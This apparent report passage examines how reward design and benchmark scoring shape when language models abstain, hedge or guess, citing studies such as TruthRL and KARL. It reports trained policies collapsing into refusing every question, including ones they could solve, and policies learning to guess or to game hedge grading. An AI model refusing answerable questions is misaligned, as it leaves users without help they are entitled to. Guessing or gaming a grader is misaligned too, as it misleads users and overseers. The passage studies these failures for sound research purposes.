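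Labelers may also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the people who judged the answers. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more errors than usual in cautious answers, although the researchers found fewer there. Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68, but some of that may have other causes, because the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent.

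By contrast, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that human judges were not biased against hedges when asked to decide whether an answer was correct. This suggests that people can look past the wording if they have a clear question and a way to check the facts, both of which labelers often lack when they compare whole answers.

### When hedged answers are more often wrong

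A reward model could learn to penalize hedges even from labelers who care only about correctness. When Zhou and colleagues prompted language models to express their confidence, 53 percent of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32 percent of the hedged ones. Suppose a labeler compares one answer of each kind and always knows which are right. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, only the confident one is right in 36 percent of pairs and only the hedged one in 15 percent. In the other 49 percent, both are right or both are wrong. The size of the reward gap the model learns between confident and hedged answers then depends on how those equal pairs are handled.

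| Treatment of the equally correct pairs | Share of wins for the confident answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Counted as half a win each | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Confident answer wins if both are right, hedged answer if both are wrong | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Hedged answer always wins | 0.36 | −0.57 |

Counting ties as half wins cuts the penalty for hedging roughly in half. The third rule, which follows the order that Fein and colleagues recommend, nearly removes the penalty. The last rule rewards every hedge, much as OpenAI's labelers may have done, and trains the policy to hedge too much. In practice, two answers to the same question are more likely to be both right or both wrong than this calculation assumes. This would increase the share of equal pairs, so the rule for handling them would matter more.

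A labeler can follow the third rule only if they know whether the answers are right. On a question about peroxide and wool, a labeler who doesn't know may pick whichever answer sounds more certain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends that developers offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option for such cases and not penalize labelers for using it. The developer could then send those pairs to someone who can check the facts.

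## Rewarding a system for saying it does not know

A system that is asked what hydrogen peroxide does to wool can reply "I don't know". This *abstention* is neither right nor wrong, so the developer has to decide what it earns. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and an abstention earns a. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than an abstention earns whenever

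p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

The table gives this threshold for several sets of rewards.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

In the first two rows, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Raising the penalty for mistakes doesn't help if it applies to abstentions too.

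When a learned reward model supplies the rewards, nobody chooses the reward for each kind of answer. Reward models tend to score hedged answers low, and one that also scored "I don't know" below a confident mistake would train the policy to guess every time. Most research on abstention avoids this problem by using questions with known answers, so a program or a language model can grade each response against a reference.

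### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". WildBench gave some, but its rating scale may still place an abstention below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers who choose models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose ones that guess. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it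 often abstained.

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from the tests. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20 percent of birthdays at that stage.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. With a confidence threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and an abstention earns 0. The right threshold depends on the use, since a mistake about an elevator's capacity does more harm than one about an acronym, and a model can't adjust its answers to a penalty that isn't stated.

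Kalai and colleagues tested which kind of scoring favors a more careful system. They had four models from 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this method lowered all four scores, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question included a penalty of 1 for mistakes, the method raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped slightly when the question included a statement that there was no penalty for mistakes, but only because the researchers had changed the method for that case so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

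Stating the penalty helped even without the precaution. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

### How GRPO treats an abstention

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm gives each response an *advantage*:

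advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows three groups of four responses, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Responses in the group | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
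|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 1 abstaining, 2 wrong | −0.25 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstaining, 1 wrong | 0.25 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 1 abstaining, 3 wrong | −0.75 | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

An abstention gets a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and a negative advantage if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The share of correct answers among the group's attempts is in effect an estimate of the policy's chance of being right, and the threshold is one half. More generally, if a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer earns −c, the sign changes when that share reaches (a + c)/(1 + c).

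In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with these three rewards. They describe the effect more simply, counting a group as discouraging abstention if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer. The first group in the table fits that description but makes abstention more likely. Abstentions did become rarer during training in the groups that fit the description, probably because most of those groups contained more correct answers than wrong ones.

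If abstentions earned −1, all four responses in the third group would have the same reward and an advantage of 0. The policy would then learn nothing from the group, even though one response abstained and the other three were wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the rewards when a group contains only two of the three outcomes. The advantages then depend on how many responses had each outcome. A wrong answer grouped with three abstentions gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty therefore matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

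Such groups become scarce when a policy rarely answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the threshold then moves to 50 percent, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the intended threshold is 82 percent, but training would encourage the policy to answer questions it gets right only 60 percent of the time.

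Some versions of the algorithm subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids this shift. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that even then, a policy that never abstains can't learn how cautious it should be. They used rewards of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which give a threshold of t. If every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the mean cancels the change.

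### Three-valued rewards in practice

Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with up to 50 web pages supplied for each. A larger language model graded the answers. The table shows the results on CRAG test questions, with the abstention rate calculated from the other two columns. R-Tuning, an earlier method, uses examples to train the model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed to answer before training. Here, those were the questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

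| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, abstention earns −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with two-valued rewards, three-valued rewards halved the share of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.18 times the benefit of a correct one. Averaged over CRAG and three other test sets, the policy's accuracy fell by 7.8 points and its share of wrong answers fell by 28.9 points. Accuracy fell most on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Correct answers there fell from 26.1 to 15.0 percent, and wrong answers fell from 73.7 to 15.9 percent.

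Wei and colleagues judge their methods mainly by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score values each outcome as the three-valued reward does, so it favors the policy trained on that reward. Even if each abstention counted as half a mistake, that policy would lead on CRAG, by 25.2 to 20.7.

Wei and colleagues also tried a bonus for abstaining on questions the model had missed in all 256 attempts. The bonus raised the two-valued version's score from 20.8 to 27.4 but lowered the three-valued version's from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the list of unknown questions became outdated as the policy improved. Adding a reward for good reasoning did not raise the score.

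DPO, which learns from fixed pairs, was much less effective. For questions the model could not answer, the researchers marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer, and the trained model scored 6.8. Collecting new pairs after each round of training raised the score to 28.0 by the third round, but it fell to 19.0 in the fourth.

### Choosing the reward for abstention

When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstention, the policy abstained more often, as the threshold formula predicts. It abstained on 15.4 percent of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0 percent with 0 and 33.7 percent with 0.5. They conclude that 0 works best, but their score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the policy trained with 0.5 would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the one trained with 0.

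Smaller models can react more abruptly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Reward for abstention | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen, 4 billion: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
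| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

Before training, Granite chose the right option for 46.8 percent of the questions. A model with no means of separating its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by answering every question when the threshold is below that figure and none when it is above. Granite came close to this pattern. Qwen, which started at 67.5 percent, changed more gradually, and with a reward of 0.3 it was right on 82 percent of the questions it answered.

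The training did not always improve the score it was meant to raise. When an abstention scored 0, the trained Qwen averaged 0.29 points per question. The untrained model averaged 0.38 when the researchers simply added "I don't know" to the options. The test had only about 100 questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

Before training, Granite abstained in only 0.03 percent of its responses to open-ended mathematics problems. With eight responses per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model got 66 percent of the problems right and 34 percent wrong, and never abstained.

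Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the reference answers. After both steps, the model was right on 35 percent of the problems, wrong on 26 percent and abstained on 39 percent. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the share of correct answers fell by 31 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 8 points. Jha and colleagues, however, present the result as halving the untrained model's errors with a moderate loss of accuracy.

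### When a policy stops answering

If a policy is right on 30 percent of questions, and correct answers earn 1 point while mistakes lose 1 point, answering everything earns an average of −0.4 and refusing everything earns 0. Training can therefore raise the average reward by teaching the system to refuse every question, which makes it useless.

*KARL* (2026) reports such a collapse with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and each of these groups made abstention more likely. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, every advantage is 0 and the policy stops learning from that question.

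Developers usually penalize a policy for drifting from its starting point, but Che and colleagues show why this penalty may not keep the policy from learning to stop answering. If s is the probability of answering, both the pull from the reward and the pull back toward the starting point are multiplied by s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time, so both pulls weaken as answers become rare. The proof requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the decision to answer depends partly on something all questions share. Without that shared factor, the hard questions would not affect the easy ones. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the policy took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

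One proposed remedy is to make the reward depend on the question's difficulty. In *TIAR* (2026), an abstention earns 1 if all attempts at the question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This punishes needless abstention on easy questions more severely, but it doesn't change the threshold. If the reward for abstaining falls evenly from 1 to −1 as p rises, it equals 1 − 2p. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so the two are still equal when p is one half.

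Grading errors can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose the grader rejects 20 percent of correct answers, perhaps because they use different words from the reference. If the scoring is meant to favor answering above a 50 percent chance of being right, an answer now needs a 62.5 percent chance before it scores better than abstaining. If the grader rejects more than half of all correct answers, even an answer that is certain to be right loses points on average. This may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language model grader with a simple rule. The resulting policy answered 3.6 percent of the CRAG questions incorrectly and essentially none correctly, and abstained on the rest.

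Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that an exact-match rule had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so it does not give the rule's overall error rate.

Excessive abstention can also spread to other subjects. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, the Llama model abstained on 91.3 percent of grade-school mathematics problems. The policy trained with three-valued rewards abstained on 2.7 percent of them and got 84.6 percent right, slightly more than before training.

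### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of teaching a policy when to abstain, a developer can have it answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70 percent chance of rain. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. It is then p², so the policy also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. By contrast, the confidence reward of Leng and colleagues in PPO-C always favors one extreme or the other.

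Not every scoring rule for forecasts works here. If the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the actual outcome replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The policy could do better by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that low confidence would often be justified. In the table, AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

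| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

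Wei and colleagues object that a perfectly calibrated system that always answers will still give wrong answers. A developer can prevent many of these by showing an answer only if the system's confidence in it exceeds a threshold, as Che and colleagues recommend. The developer can then use the same system with a threshold of 50 percent for a trivia game and 90 percent for a medical service, without retraining it. The system also can't learn to stop answering, because it answers every question during training.

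This approach depends on the confidence being accurate for the questions users ask. Terven and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate whether each answer from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right. At thresholds of 65 and 85 percent on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the system showed answers to an average of 30.9 percent of questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the Qwen model's own confidence showed answers to 20.2 percent, of which 23.0 percent were wrong. But on a second set of questions, 43.0 percent of the answers the new system showed were wrong, and it scored below a system that always abstained. The researchers also compared several ways of training the answering model itself to abstain, but none consistently improved results across three repetitions.

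### Hedges and partly correct answers

A three-way grader needs a rule for hedged answers such as "Peroxide probably yellows wool, but I'm not sure." If it counts a hedged answer as correct when the claim is right and as an abstention when the claim is wrong, the policy scores best by hedging everything, because a hedged answer can gain a point but never lose one. If it counts every hedged answer as an abstention, the policy gets no extra reward for including a useful guess. If it ignores the hedge and grades only the claim, the policy gets no extra reward for expressing doubt in the answers it gives.

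Giving hedged answers smaller gains and losses avoids these problems. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.5 or −0.2, and abstaining earns 0. Abstaining is best when the chance of being right is below about 29 percent, hedging is best from there to about 62 percent, and a plain answer is best above that. The grader still has to recognize hedges reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit any wording the grader misses. The grading instructions that Wei and colleagues used include rules for numbers, lists and contradictions, but none for hedges.

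Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories leave out other ways of handling doubt, such as omitting a detail or asking a question. The categories also leave out degrees of error. Suppose a biography counts as wrong if it contains a single false claim, and each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right. A biography with 13 claims then has a 51 percent chance of being fully correct, and one with 14 claims has a 49 percent chance. If the reward is 1 for a correct biography, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong biography, the policy should write the first and refuse the second, although leaving out one doubtful claim would be better than refusing.

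### Questions without a single right answer

All these results come from questions with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues told their grader to assume that the reference was always correct. That assumption is reasonable for the year of a film's release, but not when 60 percent of people prefer a short answer about the sweater and 40 percent prefer a long one.

Suppose labelers split 60 to 40 on a question, and a developer grades each response by the opinion of one randomly chosen labeler. The majority's choice is then "right" 60 percent of the time. If the confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent, the policy should always give the short answer. If the threshold is 75 percent, the policy should say that it doesn't know, even though it may be able to predict exactly how opinion is divided. Rewarding calibrated confidence has a similar problem, because the ideal confidence would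 be 60 percent, which a user would probably take as doubt about the facts.

A system can answer "I don't know" to a question about values when it could have given a useful answer, such as a description of the main positions and the reasons for them. A grader with a single reference answer might mark that description as wrong, as contradictory or as an abstention. Rewarding abstention on such questions could therefore teach a system to avoid controversial subjects even when it knows a lot about them.

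The answers to other questions depend on something the user left out. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A developer can reward a clarifying question only if the grader has a category for it.
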